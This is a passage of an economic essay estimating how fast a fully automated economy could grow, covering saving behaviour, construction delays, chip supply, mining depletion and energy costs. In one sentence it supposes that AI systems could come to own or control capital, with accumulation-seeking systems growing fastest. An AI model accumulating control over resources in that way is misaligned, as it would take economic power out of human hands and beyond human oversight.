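If impatience is negligible, people reinvest a share 1/η of net output, which is all of it at η = 1 and half of it at η = 2.

For a rich country today, the same rule gives a plausible result. A return of 5%, impatience of 1% and η = 2 imply that consumption per person grows by 2% a year. But in Solow's model of such an economy, the return on capital adjusts to the growth rate. Under full automation, production methods determine the return, and saving determines how much of it becomes growth.

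### Estimates of η

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts most relevant estimates of η between 1 and 2. In 2018, Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. The economists were advising on how governments should value distant benefits, so their answers are partly ethical judgements and only weak evidence of how much people would save.

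Raj Chetty estimated η in 2006 from how much people work as their wages rise. If extra income quickly lost its value, they would work much less. They cut their hours only modestly, which Chetty argues makes an η above two hard to justify.

Studies of how saving responds to interest rates point to higher values of η. Tomáš Havránek's *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (2015) collects 2,735 such estimates and corrects them for journals' preference for strong results. For people who own financial assets, the corrected average implies an η of about 2.5 to 3.3. They are probably the most relevant group, since they would receive most of an automated economy's income. At η = 3 and 1% impatience, the economy in the main case doubles in 7.6 years, twice as long as at η = 1.5.

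All of this evidence comes from settings where returns were a few per cent a year, and nobody has observed how people would save if they could safely earn 28%.

### Binder's long-run rate with consumption

Binder applies the Ramsey rule to his input-output results. His fullest calculation includes robots and computers, costlier mining and energy, and construction delays, with plants running at the emergency setting. It gives growth of 0.59 a year with full reinvestment and 0.32 with Ramsey saving, so consumption lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.2. At present running hours, Ramsey saving lowers the growth rate from 0.45 to 0.23, which gives a doubling time of three years.

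These pairs of rates match an η of about 1.5 and impatience of about 10% a year. Ten per cent is far more than ordinary impatience, but Binder notes that political instability or the risk of catastrophe could make people discount the future heavily. With impatience of 1%, the rate of 0.59 would fall only to 0.39, and the economy would double in 1.8 years. Raising η to 3 as well would lengthen the doubling time to 3.6 years. A range of roughly two to four years seems reasonable for an economy that consumes part of its output, if Binder's production figures are right.

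In his later essay, Binder says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services going to people. That is twice the roughly ten months his model gives with full reinvestment and no construction delays. Halving the growth rate of 0.59 a year, which accounts for delays, gives a doubling time of about 28 months.

These are all long-run rates for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. It would still have to reinvest more than half its net output indefinitely, and even China in the 2010s invested only 45% of its gross output.

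### Why owners might save a lot

Trammell and Korinek conclude that high returns could raise or lower the saving rate. Each dollar saved earns more, which encourages saving, but savers also become richer and can afford to consume more today.

Saving is unlikely to fall enough to stop growth. Suppose better technology doubles the main-case return from 28% to 57%. At η = 2 and 1% impatience, growth also doubles, from about 14% to 28%. For any constant η, growth keeps accelerating as long as improving technology keeps raising the return. Lower saving would cancel this acceleration only if η rose without limit, meaning that people lost interest in extra consumption faster and faster as they got richer.

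Full automation would also shift income from wages to profits. This should raise saving, because wage earners now save less of their income than people who live mostly from capital. Ownership of firms is very concentrated. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that the richest tenth of American households owned 93% of publicly traded shares in 2023, while the poorer half owned 1%.

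Trammell argues that the most persistent savers would eventually own almost everything. Today, extra capital lowers the return on capital and raises wages, which partly counteracts the concentration of wealth. Under full automation, extra capital would have neither effect. Someone who spent an inheritance could not rebuild it by working, while a family trust that reinvested its income would keep growing.

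The economy's average reinvested share would rise even if nobody's habits changed, because capital grows faster when its owners reinvest more. Suppose a tenth of the capital belongs to people who reinvest 90% of their net income, and the rest to people who reinvest half. In the main case, the first group's capital grows at 25.5% a year and the second group's at 14.2%. After 20 years, the first group owns just over half of all capital, and the average reinvested share has risen from 54% to 71%.

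By then the economy has doubled five times, to 32 times its original size. Selection among savers therefore matters in the distant future but has little effect during the first two or three doublings, when growth depends on the saving habits of whoever already owns the capital.

The savers also might not keep saving. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas pointed out that past industrialists often accumulated wealth to win admiration and then spent it on things like libraries. Others left it to heirs who squandered it. Trammell agreed that this has kept fortunes from taking over the economy, but thought that much longer lives or better-designed trusts could prevent such losses.

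### Competition between countries and firms

A country that fears its neighbour has another reason to reinvest. Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years and more than seven times as much after five. A government that expected this might restrict consumption even if its citizens wanted more of it.

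However, countries also compete by building weapons. Weapons don't make other machines, so military spending has the same effect as consumption in the growth formula. If rivalry eliminated household consumption but 30% of output went to weapons, the economy in the main case would double in 3.8 years instead of 2.4. In a long contest, the best strategy is to build factories first and weapons later, but this is dangerous if a rival might attack in the meantime. Rivalry is therefore a stronger reason to expect low household consumption than to expect maximum growth.

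Competition between firms also pushes up investment in growing industries. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly twice that. Wachter and Wachter conclude that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match.

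That $380 billion was only 1.2% of American GDP. Firms can increase investment quickly by attracting money from elsewhere, but they can't all do so at once. If every firm tries to expand, they bid up the return offered to savers, and total investment rises only if households, foreigners or governments consume less. Competition between firms therefore affects total investment mostly through the return on saving, which the Ramsey rule already includes.

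### Why people might save less

Governments may tax capital to support people who have lost their wages. Such a tax would slow growth more than it does today, because growth in an automated economy depends on saving. If a 40% tax on capital income funds equal cash payments to everyone, the after-tax return in the main case falls from 28% to 17%. With η = 1.5 and 1% impatience, growth falls from 18.2% to 10.7% a year, and the doubling time rises from 3.8 to 6.5 years.

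In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) model an economy in which households with higher returns on capital come to own more of it. They find that taxing capital income and deliberately slowing automation both reduce growth, but that taxing capital to fund a basic income is the better way to protect workers.

Redistribution need not slow growth this much. Trammell points out that in the AK model a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, leaves the incentive to save unchanged because it takes the same fraction of spending every year. The tax would narrow the gap in living standards but would not stop capital from becoming more concentrated. A government could also hand out shares instead of cash. Growth would then depend on whether the new owners kept the shares or sold them to pay for consumption.

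A single country would find it hard to tax capital heavily, because existing machines seldom move but investors can build new ones elsewhere. If someone owns equal amounts of capital in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes, that country will hold twice as much of their capital as the other after about eight years at a 5% return. At the main case's return of 28%, this takes less than a year and a half. Trammell therefore thinks that effective capital taxes would need international agreement, which would be harder to reach when a country that refused could soon outgrow the rest.

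He also suggests requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth, as American law requires of charitable foundations. The foundations' minimum of 5% of assets a year would have little effect, because with a 28% return capital would still grow at 23% a year and double every three years.

Investors who fear losing their capital behave as if they were more impatient. If they expect a 10% chance each year that a war, a coup or an AI disaster will take everything they own, they have less reason to reinvest. In the main case with η = 1.5, raising impatience from 1% to 10% lengthens the doubling time from 3.8 years to 5.7. The effect is smaller at higher returns, adding only about four months with Binder's rate of 0.59.

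Older owners may save less too. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which retired people own most of the capital and want to spend it. Today, young workers save part of their wages and gradually replace the capital that retired people sell. Under full automation, the young would have no wages to save, so growth would depend on how much their parents gave or left them.

People may also want to consume more as soon as they expect to be rich. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that hopes of future AI profits are already raising American share prices, which leads shareholders to spend more. An automated economy would also offer new things to buy, such as the custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care that Binder mentions. If a new medicine could add ten healthy years to someone's life, they would probably buy it right away rather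 than invest the money to own more factories later.

Services that only people can provide may lower the return on saving for those who mainly want such services. In the same interview, Trammell observed that robots might multiply quickly while the number of ballerinas stayed the same. The price of a robot, measured in ballet tickets, would then keep falling, and so would the return on saving for someone who mainly wanted to see ballet.

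This need not slow capital growth. In the earlier example where only the machine-makers are automated, consumption grows a third as fast as capital. Because people get richer more slowly, an extra unit of consumption keeps more of its value, so they have more reason to save. With η = 1.5 and a 1% rate of impatience, the two effects together make capital grow at 23% a year instead of 18%, while consumption grows at only 8%.

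### Who would buy the output?

A common objection is that a rapidly growing economy would run out of customers. In the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Building more car factories seems pointless if people have lost their wages and already have all the cars they want.

A fully reinvesting economy would mostly produce goods for other firms rather than consumer goods such as cars. The steelworks buys a crane, the crane maker buys steel, and a robot maker buys both. The full price of each product also goes to somebody as profit, rent or payments to suppliers, so there is enough income to buy everything the economy produces, even if nobody earns wages.

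Imas found that automation would shrink the economy through a lack of demand only if the owners reached a firm limit on what they wanted to consume and left the rest of their income uninvested. He considers this combination very unlikely while new machines earn high returns.

Temporary slumps are more plausible. Harrod's theory of the trade cycle applies especially to an economy that sells mostly to investors, because investors' orders depend on what they expect other firms to order. If firms cut investment by a fifth, demand falls by 4% when investment is 20% of output and by 14% when it is 70%.

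People usually build factories to make things that somebody will eventually want, and wants may not double every two years forever. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output grows at a continuous rate of 0.32 a year, a tenfold increase takes about seven years, so a lack of further wants is unlikely to stop the first three doublings. After 20 years at that rate, output would be about 600 times its starting level, and it is much harder to say what ordinary households would do with their share.

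Growth could continue beyond that point if the people in control wanted capital for its own sake or for an enormous project. Other commenters suggested arms races and attempts to remake the world to fit an ideology, neither of which has an obvious limit. One compared the economy to automated factories on an alien planet, which can keep expanding whether or not the native animals want their products. The reader replied that the question assumed humans stay in control, and that arms races and giant monuments are special cases rather than the normal result of economic growth.

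That reply is fair. The accounting shows that an economy can grow without mass consumption, but not whether anyone would choose this or whether most people would share in the output. A small group of owners who reinvested nearly everything could keep industry growing quickly while people without capital or transfers became poorer. AI systems could also come to own or control the capital, and Patel expects those that prefer accumulation to grow fastest. If voters instead controlled the economy and chose to consume 70% of its output, it would take 14 years to double in the main case.

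## Construction time and the first doubling

The basic formula assumes that a factory starts producing as soon as its builders have paid for the materials. Real factories take months or years to build, and the steel and concrete in them produce nothing until they open. A delay of up to a year adds several months to each doubling. The first doubling takes longer than the later ones because today's economy makes few of the machines an automated one would need. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, and another two to double again.

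### Growth with a delay

Suppose that capital takes τ years to start producing after the economy pays for it. The capital that comes into use today then comes from the output of τ years ago. In an economy growing at rate g, output at that time was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ). With full reinvestment and no wear, working capital therefore grows by Y × e^(−gτ) a year instead of by Y. Dividing by K, which equals vY, gives

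**g = (1/v) × e^(−gτ)**

The growth rate is on both sides of the equation because a construction delay reduces growth less in a slower economy. The equation can be solved by repeated substitution. With v = 3 and a one-year delay, a first guess of 0.333 gives 0.239 on the right-hand side. Substituting 0.239 gives 0.263, the next step gives 0.256, and the values settle at 0.258. The table shows doubling times in years.

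| Delay (years) | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

A one-year construction delay adds about seven months to the doubling time at a capital-output ratio of three, and about six months at a ratio of one. The delay matters much more at the lower ratio, where the economy would otherwise double in eight months, so delays reduce the benefit of a low ratio. Without a delay, cutting the ratio from three to one makes the economy double three times as fast, but with a five-year delay it doubles only 1.7 times as fast.

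Unfinished projects tie up a lot of capital in a fast-growing economy, because most of its investment is recent. With a capital-to-output ratio of three and a one-year construction delay, unfinished capital is worth 0.9 years of output, on top of the three years' worth in use. With a ratio of one, it is worth 0.8 years of output, or more than two fifths of all capital. In a present-day economy that invests 20% of its output, the same delay would tie up only 0.2 years of output.

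### How long building takes

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses as an example of current best practice. Most factories take one to two years. Standard machinery arrives within weeks of an order, but specialised equipment can take more than a year. Binder thinks that robot crews working day and night, with AI organising deliveries, could finish most structures in three to six months. The Shanghai factory makes that plausible for similar factories, but it is weak evidence that power stations or chip plants could be built that quickly.

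The delay in the formula is shorter than the construction time because builders spend money gradually. If a factory takes six months to build, they pay for the first concrete about six months before the factory opens and for the last machine just before it opens. On average, they spend each dollar about three months before the opening.

Binder put separate delays for structures and equipment into his input-output model. The table gives the annual growth rate, assuming plants at the emergency setting, central estimates of robot and computer costs, and full reinvestment.

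| Equipment delay (years) | No structure delay | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Even with the longest delays in the table, the economy doubles in 18 months, compared with 10 or 11 months with no delays. Equipment delays matter about as much as equally long structure delays, because structures make up almost exactly half of the capital in the model.

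Official capital values already include part of the cost of waiting for construction. Investors who tie up money for two years at 5% interest need to recover about 10% more, so industries whose facilities take longer to build have somewhat higher capital-output ratios. Binder ignores this overlap when he adds the delays, which makes his growth rates slightly too low. The overlap of 10% makes little difference, because in an economy growing at 0.49 a year, a two-year wait multiplies the effective cost of a building by about 2.7.

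Binder's fullest calculation assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Since the average dollar is tied up for half the construction time, the six-month delay corresponds to a one-year build, which is slower than he expects from robots. These delays lower growth from 0.51 to 0.45 a year at present running hours, from 0.70 to 0.59 at the emergency setting, and from 1.20 to 0.95 if plants never stop. The share of growth lost rises from 12% to 21% because a faster-growing economy could have produced more with the capital that is tied up.

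### Starting from a small automated sector

Those growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today, the six industries that would dominate the fastest-growing mix produce only a tenth of American output. Binder uses a simple model to show why this slows the first doubling.

Suppose investors build a group of fully automated factories that reinvest everything they make. The existing economy, whose output Y₀ stays constant, also sends them a share i of its output each year as machines and buildings. The capital of the automated sector, K, then changes at the rate

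**dK/dt = gK + iY₀**

The first term is what the factories add by reproducing themselves, and the second is what they receive from outside. If K starts at zero, then after t years

**K = (iY₀/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)**

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy, which requires capital of vY₀. Setting K equal to vY₀ and solving for t gives the time of the first doubling:

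**t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/i)**

Private investment in structures, equipment and housing is about 13% of American GDP. Binder treats this as a rough upper limit for i, because most other output is consumer goods and services that a factory can't use. With g = 0.6, v = 3 and i = 13%, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. The automated sector's output equals 6% of the old economy's after one year, 17% after two, 36% after three and 72% after four. The second doubling takes another 1.8 years and the third 1.4, approaching the steady doubling time of 1.2 years.

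The next table shows the time to the first doubling for other growth rates and investment shares, with v = 3.

| Share of existing output invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 5% | 9.8 years | 6.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12 years | 6.8 years |

At g = 0.6, cutting the investment share from 13% to 0.1% makes the seed 130 times smaller but less than triples the wait, because a smaller seed just needs more doublings and each one is short. A country that restricted automation to a few small industrial zones would therefore delay rapid growth by several years, or longer if it also limited how much those zones could reinvest.

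The 4.5-year estimate uses two different capital-output ratios. Its growth rate of 0.6 implies a ratio of about 1.5, but the amount of capital to be built assumes a ratio of three. Using both makes sense if the automated sector has to match the whole present economy, including houses. If it only has to match the old economy's output of machines and other industrial goods, the second ratio should also be 1.5, and the time falls to 3.4 years. But sending all 13% to the new sector would leave nothing to replace the old economy's worn-out capital. At 5% depreciation a year, the old economy would lose about a fifth of its capital in 4.5 years, so its output would not stay constant.

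### Binder's model of the transition

The simple model also treats a dollar of houses and a dollar of lathes as equally useful to a new factory. Binder therefore modelled the transition with the 2017 American tables, using the 71-sector version because the detailed one would have made the calculation too slow.

An imaginary planner controls the economy. At every moment, the planner chooses how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capital to build in each industry. Three restrictions limit those choices:

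- An industry can't produce more than its installed capital allows, although it can produce less or shut down.
- The supply of each product must cover what industries use up, what they need to replace worn-out capital, what households consume and what goes into new capital.
- The economy can't run investment backwards by turning finished buildings into fresh concrete.

Household consumption of each product stays at its present level, net exports stay fixed, and new capital starts producing immediately. A computer then finds the fastest growth path that satisfies all the restrictions.

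Some industries double their output much sooner than others. Machinery and primary metals double within months, because current production is tiny compared with what fast growth requires and these industries receive new capital first. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the industries that matter most for growth, because they are already large and need a lot of capital per unit of output. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's physical size, since every other industry uses energy.

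| Assumptions | Energy output doubles | Reaches four times | Reaches eight times | Later steady doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present running hours | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Robots and computers at central cost, present running hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Robots and computers at central cost, emergency setting | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years | 1.0 years |

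Paying for robots and computers delays the first doubling by only about two months. Longer running hours save almost two years, because existing plants can produce more before new ones are built. This estimate may be somewhat too optimistic for energy. American utilities run at 73% of capacity in Binder's data, so running them at full capacity would supply 37% more. Capacity would then have to grow by only about half for energy output to double. But new factories could use all of that spare capacity only if they drew their power outside peak hours.

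Other industries besides energy are slow too. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removed all energy inputs from a faster-growing version of his model. The maximum growth rate rose from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and machine tools and steel became the main limits.

The model's robot population grows from almost nothing to about 20 million in four years. At the emergency setting, it reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Epoch AI's 2025 study of humanoid robot parts found that factories could plausibly make 5–15 million robots a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. The early part of Binder's path is therefore roughly consistent with an estimate that doesn't rely on input-output tables.

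### The turnpike theorem

If a plan runs for long enough, whether the planner wants the most electricity, ships or shoes makes little difference to how it starts. The best plan stays close to the fastest-growing mix of goods and turns to the final goal only near the end. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow set out this result, known as the turnpike theorem, in 1958.

The capital-goods sector in the main case has $40 of capital and makes $20 of new capital goods a year. Suppose a planner wants as many shoe factories as possible in ten years, and nothing wears out. If half of all new capital goods go to shoe factories from the start, the planner gets $447 worth of factories. If all new capital goods go back into making capital goods for eight years, and then into shoe factories for two, the planner gets $2,184 worth. For any plan longer than two years, the best time to switch is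 two years before the end (after 18 years in a 20-year plan), because machine-making plant added later can't produce its own value in new capital goods before the plan ends.

A planner with only two years would build shoe factories immediately, and a government that wanted weapons for a war it expected within two years would immediately build weapons factories. The theorem describes the best plan for somebody patient, and it doesn't show that investors or governments will follow that plan. Binder also requires his planner to finish with the fastest-growing mix. The model's useful result is that the economy can get most of the way to that mix within the first few doublings.

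### Delays and saving during the transition

With construction delays, the economy takes longer to reach the right mix and grows more slowly once it gets there. The next table combines uniform delays with limits on saving, at the emergency setting. Each cell gives the years until energy output has doubled, followed by the years until it has quadrupled. The economy saves less than the limit if that is necessary to keep consumption at today's level.

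| Limit on the saved share of GDP | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then more than 10 |

Construction delays affect the time to the first doubling more than the saving rate does. Raising the limit on saving above about 70% doesn't shorten that time, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand fast enough to use the money. With no delay, energy output doubles in less than six years even if the economy saves only 20% of GDP.

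Consumption can't start growing at once, because several industries already send all their spare output to households. They need new plant before they can supply both households and a building boom. Binder therefore ran another version in which consumption starts to grow after a year. At one of the higher growth rates he tried, the first doubling took 3.2 years instead of 2.4.

The version with fixed consumption is useful as a limiting case but unlikely to happen. The share of output saved passes 60% in the second year and approaches 90% in the fourth, far above what even China has managed. A 50% cap on that share and a half-year delay seem more realistic, and give a first doubling time of 4.3 years and a second of 2.3 years.

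All of these figures assume emergency running hours. With present hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even without delays. If a half-year delay added the same 1.7 years as it does with emergency hours, the total would be about six years. Doubling in four years therefore requires either much longer running hours or almost instant construction, and four to six years seems a safer range.

The transition could be slower than in the model because people would need time to learn. The model begins with a mature automated economy in which every investor immediately follows the best plan and builders already know how to work with robots. But the transition could also be faster, because companies will probably have expanded their robot factories, power supplies and data centres before machines can do every job. The real economy may therefore start closer to the right mix than the 2017 tables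 suggest.

Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. Higher prices would encourage owners to reopen idle factories, and more people might work in factories during the boom than before it. Both would help with the early shortage of robots. The model leaves them out because its machines can do all the work from the first day.

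### Reusing old buildings and machines

The economy already has a huge stock of houses, shops and hospitals, so it might seem quicker to convert or dismantle some of it than to build everything new. Binder let his planner demolish capital and recover part of its value. If the planner scraps a car factory, for example, other industries can use some of the building and machinery.

Even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, this brought the first doubling forward by a few months at most. Most existing capital provides things that people still consume, so the planner can't take it without lowering living standards. Much of the remaining capital that a fast-growing economy has in excess is housing, which contains little that a steelworks could use. Postponing purchases of cars, furniture and other durable goods also barely helps, because they make up less than 2% of consumption in the model.

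The model may leave out some buildings that automation would empty, because it is based on today's production methods, under which companies still need offices. An automated economy could use some of those offices for warehouses or light assembly, although few have floors strong enough for heavy machinery.

### Would advanced chips hold everything up?

Robots and data centres need advanced chips, and chip factories are among the slowest and most expensive plants to build. A factory can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, according to Stanford's review of emerging technologies. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, made about 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that customers have told TSMC's chief executive that the company's chips, not electricity, currently limit AI.

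A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested in the comments that chip production could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Replying as djbinder, Binder separated two questions: how fast today's economy could start growing, and how fast an economy could grow once it had the right industries. On the second question, he pointed out that chips are a small share of total capital and that an automated economy could make up for long construction times by having a larger chip industry.

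By the delay formula, in an economy growing at 0.6 a year, an industry whose capital takes three years to come into use needs about six times (e^(0.6 × 3)) as much investment as one with no delay. If chip plants would otherwise make up 1% of the capital stock, the extra investment would lower growth only from 0.60 to about 0.57.

The reader replied that money might not be enough to expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and that the shortage might appear at the fourth doubling, not the first. That objection is stronger for the transition than for steady growth. If a chip plant takes three years to build, extra spending cannot open another one in the first two. The makers of chip-making equipment and their suppliers also have to expand. Binder also doubted that chips would delay the transition, but his model's 71 sectors don't include a separate chip industry, so its results could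 not have shown such a delay.

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by someone who has spent over three years building and deploying AI for chip factories, gives much lower growth rates. It estimates that if capable humanoid robots arrived tomorrow, they would raise growth in chip output from 7% a year to only 8.4–9.1% over the next two to three years. For advanced chips, growth would rise from 14% to 16.8–18.2%. The main limits are the supply of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the long wait for other equipment.

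At 18% a year, the output of advanced chips would double in a little over four years, about as long as the first doubling of energy output takes in Binder's model. Chip output would fall behind during the second doubling, which takes energy output about two years. However, a forecast that covers only two or three years is too short to include many new chip plants, or new factories to equip them, so it is better evidence about the start of the transition than about the growth rate ten years later.

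The effect of the shortage would depend mostly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. By Binder's figures, a server with eight advanced chips does the work of about 130 people. Replacing all of the roughly 160 million US workers would take about ten million chips, and the industry already makes millions a year. If each worker needed 100 times as much computing, it would take about a billion chips. Chip output growing at 18% a year could not supply that many within the first few doublings, however quickly the economy built steelworks and power stations.

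## Scarce resources and tasks left to people

The main case assumes that doubling capital always doubles output, but that may stop being true as the economy grows. Machines can build more machines, but they can't make more land, copper ore or oil, and people may still have to do some of the work. If an input that doesn't grow with capital runs short, each extra dollar of capital produces less and the capital-output ratio rises.

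Metals would probably slow growth very little over the first few doublings. Replacing fossil fuels would slow it more, and could lengthen Binder's doubling time from about ten months to a year and a half. Work that only people can do might not limit industry until industry is 20 times its present size, but that depends on whether workers can switch to that work.

### A resource with a 5% share

Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, a share that is not noticeably rising. They add a fixed resource, which they call land, to a fully automated economy. With a share of exactly 5%, and capital doing all the work, output is

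**Y = cK^0.95 × W^0.05**

where W is the fixed amount of the resource and c the level of technology. Doubling capital now raises output by 93%, so each doubling multiplies the capital-output ratio by 2^0.05, or about 1.035. After ten doublings, a ratio of 3 has become about 4.2. With full reinvestment and 5% wear, capital then takes 3.7 years to double instead of 2.4. The ten doublings together take about six years longer than they would without the limit.

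The result depends heavily on the resource's share.

| Resource share of income | Ratio after ten doublings of capital (years) | Doubling time by then (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 12 | 21 |

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a share of 10% and find that output eventually stagnates if technology does not advance. With a share of 5%, growth would stop when the capital-to-output ratio reached 20, but that would take almost 55 doublings.

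Modest technical progress would prevent scarce resources from halting growth. In Trammell and Korinek's model, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by resources' share of income. If that share were 5% and technology improved by 1% a year, output could keep growing at 20% a year, and the capital-to-output ratio would settle at four.

### A resource with no substitute

The 5% case is mild because, under the Cobb-Douglas function, producers can replace the resource with capital indefinitely, for example by building taller factories on the same land. If instead every unit of output needed a fixed amount of some mineral, and the supply could support only twice today's output, the economy would double once and then stop growing, however many machines it built. No one could predict this limit from the mineral's present share of income, because a plentiful material is cheap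 until it runs short.

Suppose a resource in fixed supply now earns 5% of income, and the elasticity of substitution between it and capital is one half. Output can then never exceed 20 times its present level. If 5% of capital wears out each year, growth stops when output is about 17 times its present level and capital is 114 times its present level. By then most income goes to the resource's owners.

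Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Rare-earth metals, for instance, exist at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so people could keep extracting them with enough energy. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it. However, an automated economy could reach such a limit sooner. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would match all that sunlight after about 280 years of 3% growth, but after only 30 years in the main case.

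### Costlier mining

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the effect of depletion by raising the capital that mines and wells need per unit of output. The growth rates below assume full reinvestment, plants at the emergency setting and central cost estimates for robots and computers. The ratios assume 5% wear.

| Capital per unit of mined output | Growth, all mining affected | Doubling time (years) | Implied ratio (years) | Growth, only oil and gas affected | Growth, only copper, nickel, lead and zinc affected |
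|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.79 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 times | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 5 times | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 10 times | 0.32 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 20 times | 0.17 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

In his later essay, Binder argues that much costlier mining would barely affect growth because the industry accounts for only about 1% of output. But his own results suggest a larger effect. Every increase in mining capital equal to its starting amount adds about 0.16 years to the capital-to-output ratio, which starts at 1.2 years. This implies that mines and wells hold about an eighth of the fast-growing economy's capital. Most of that is in oil and gas, which by the same calculation use roughly 30 times as much capital as copper, nickel, lead and zinc combined.

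### Why energy matters more than metals

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would require mining about as much again, from poorer ore. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the grade of newly mined ore would fall from about 0.5% copper to 0.37%. Miners would then have to process about 1.4 times as much rock for each tonne of copper, which would take 1.4 times as much mining capital. In an economy ten times today's size, the grade would be about 0.15%, and each tonne would take 3.3 times as much mining capital as it does today.

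The trend probably breaks down soon after that. At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable that carries the same current needs 1.6 times the cross-section but weighs half as much.

Iron matters more to an economy that builds mostly machines and structures, and it is abundant. An economy ten times as large would need only 1.4 times as much mining capital per tonne. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year in total, and considers this too high because his model doesn't let manufacturers switch materials. A few minor metals could be harder to supply. Dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, might need seven times as much capital per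 tonne in an economy ten times as large, and magnets without rare earths are much weaker.

Oil is different because people burn most of it. The world has extracted about half of its recoverable oil, leaving about 1,500 billion barrels. Binder estimates that building a second copy of today's capital stock would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel that transport and industry burn in the meantime. At that rate, the oil would run out when the economy was about two and a half to three times its present size. Binder gives both twofold and fourfold as the limit, but on any of these figures oil runs short within two doublings.

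Natural gas would last longer, since people have used only 16% of it. Shortages would begin when the economy was eight to ten times larger. Coal could support many more doublings, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

### Replacing fossil fuels

Binder also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. He assumes that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, because electric motors waste less energy than engines. Demand for electricity then rises by 42%. The table gives growth rates when a single source supplies all the electricity, at past and projected equipment costs.

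| Source | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Factories that run day and night can't rely on solar panels alone, although these look like the best option. At 2030 costs, the doubling time is 1.5 years for solar with batteries and 1.4 years for nuclear power. The implied capital-output ratio rises from 1.2 for solar alone to about 2.0 for solar with batteries and 1.8 for nuclear. None of these cases includes extra power lines or backup, so the true cost could be higher. The short-lived solar design that Binder proposes elsewhere could make it much lower.

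This weakens Binder's main result. His fullest calculation, with growth of 0.59 a year, allows for both poorer ores and the switch to renewable energy by doubling the capital that mining needs. The doubling lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.70, well above the 0.45–0.50 for solar with batteries or nuclear power. From those lower rates, the same construction delays would reduce growth to roughly 0.4 a year. The economy would then double in about 1.7 years instead of 1.2, before allowing for any consumption.

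### Weak links

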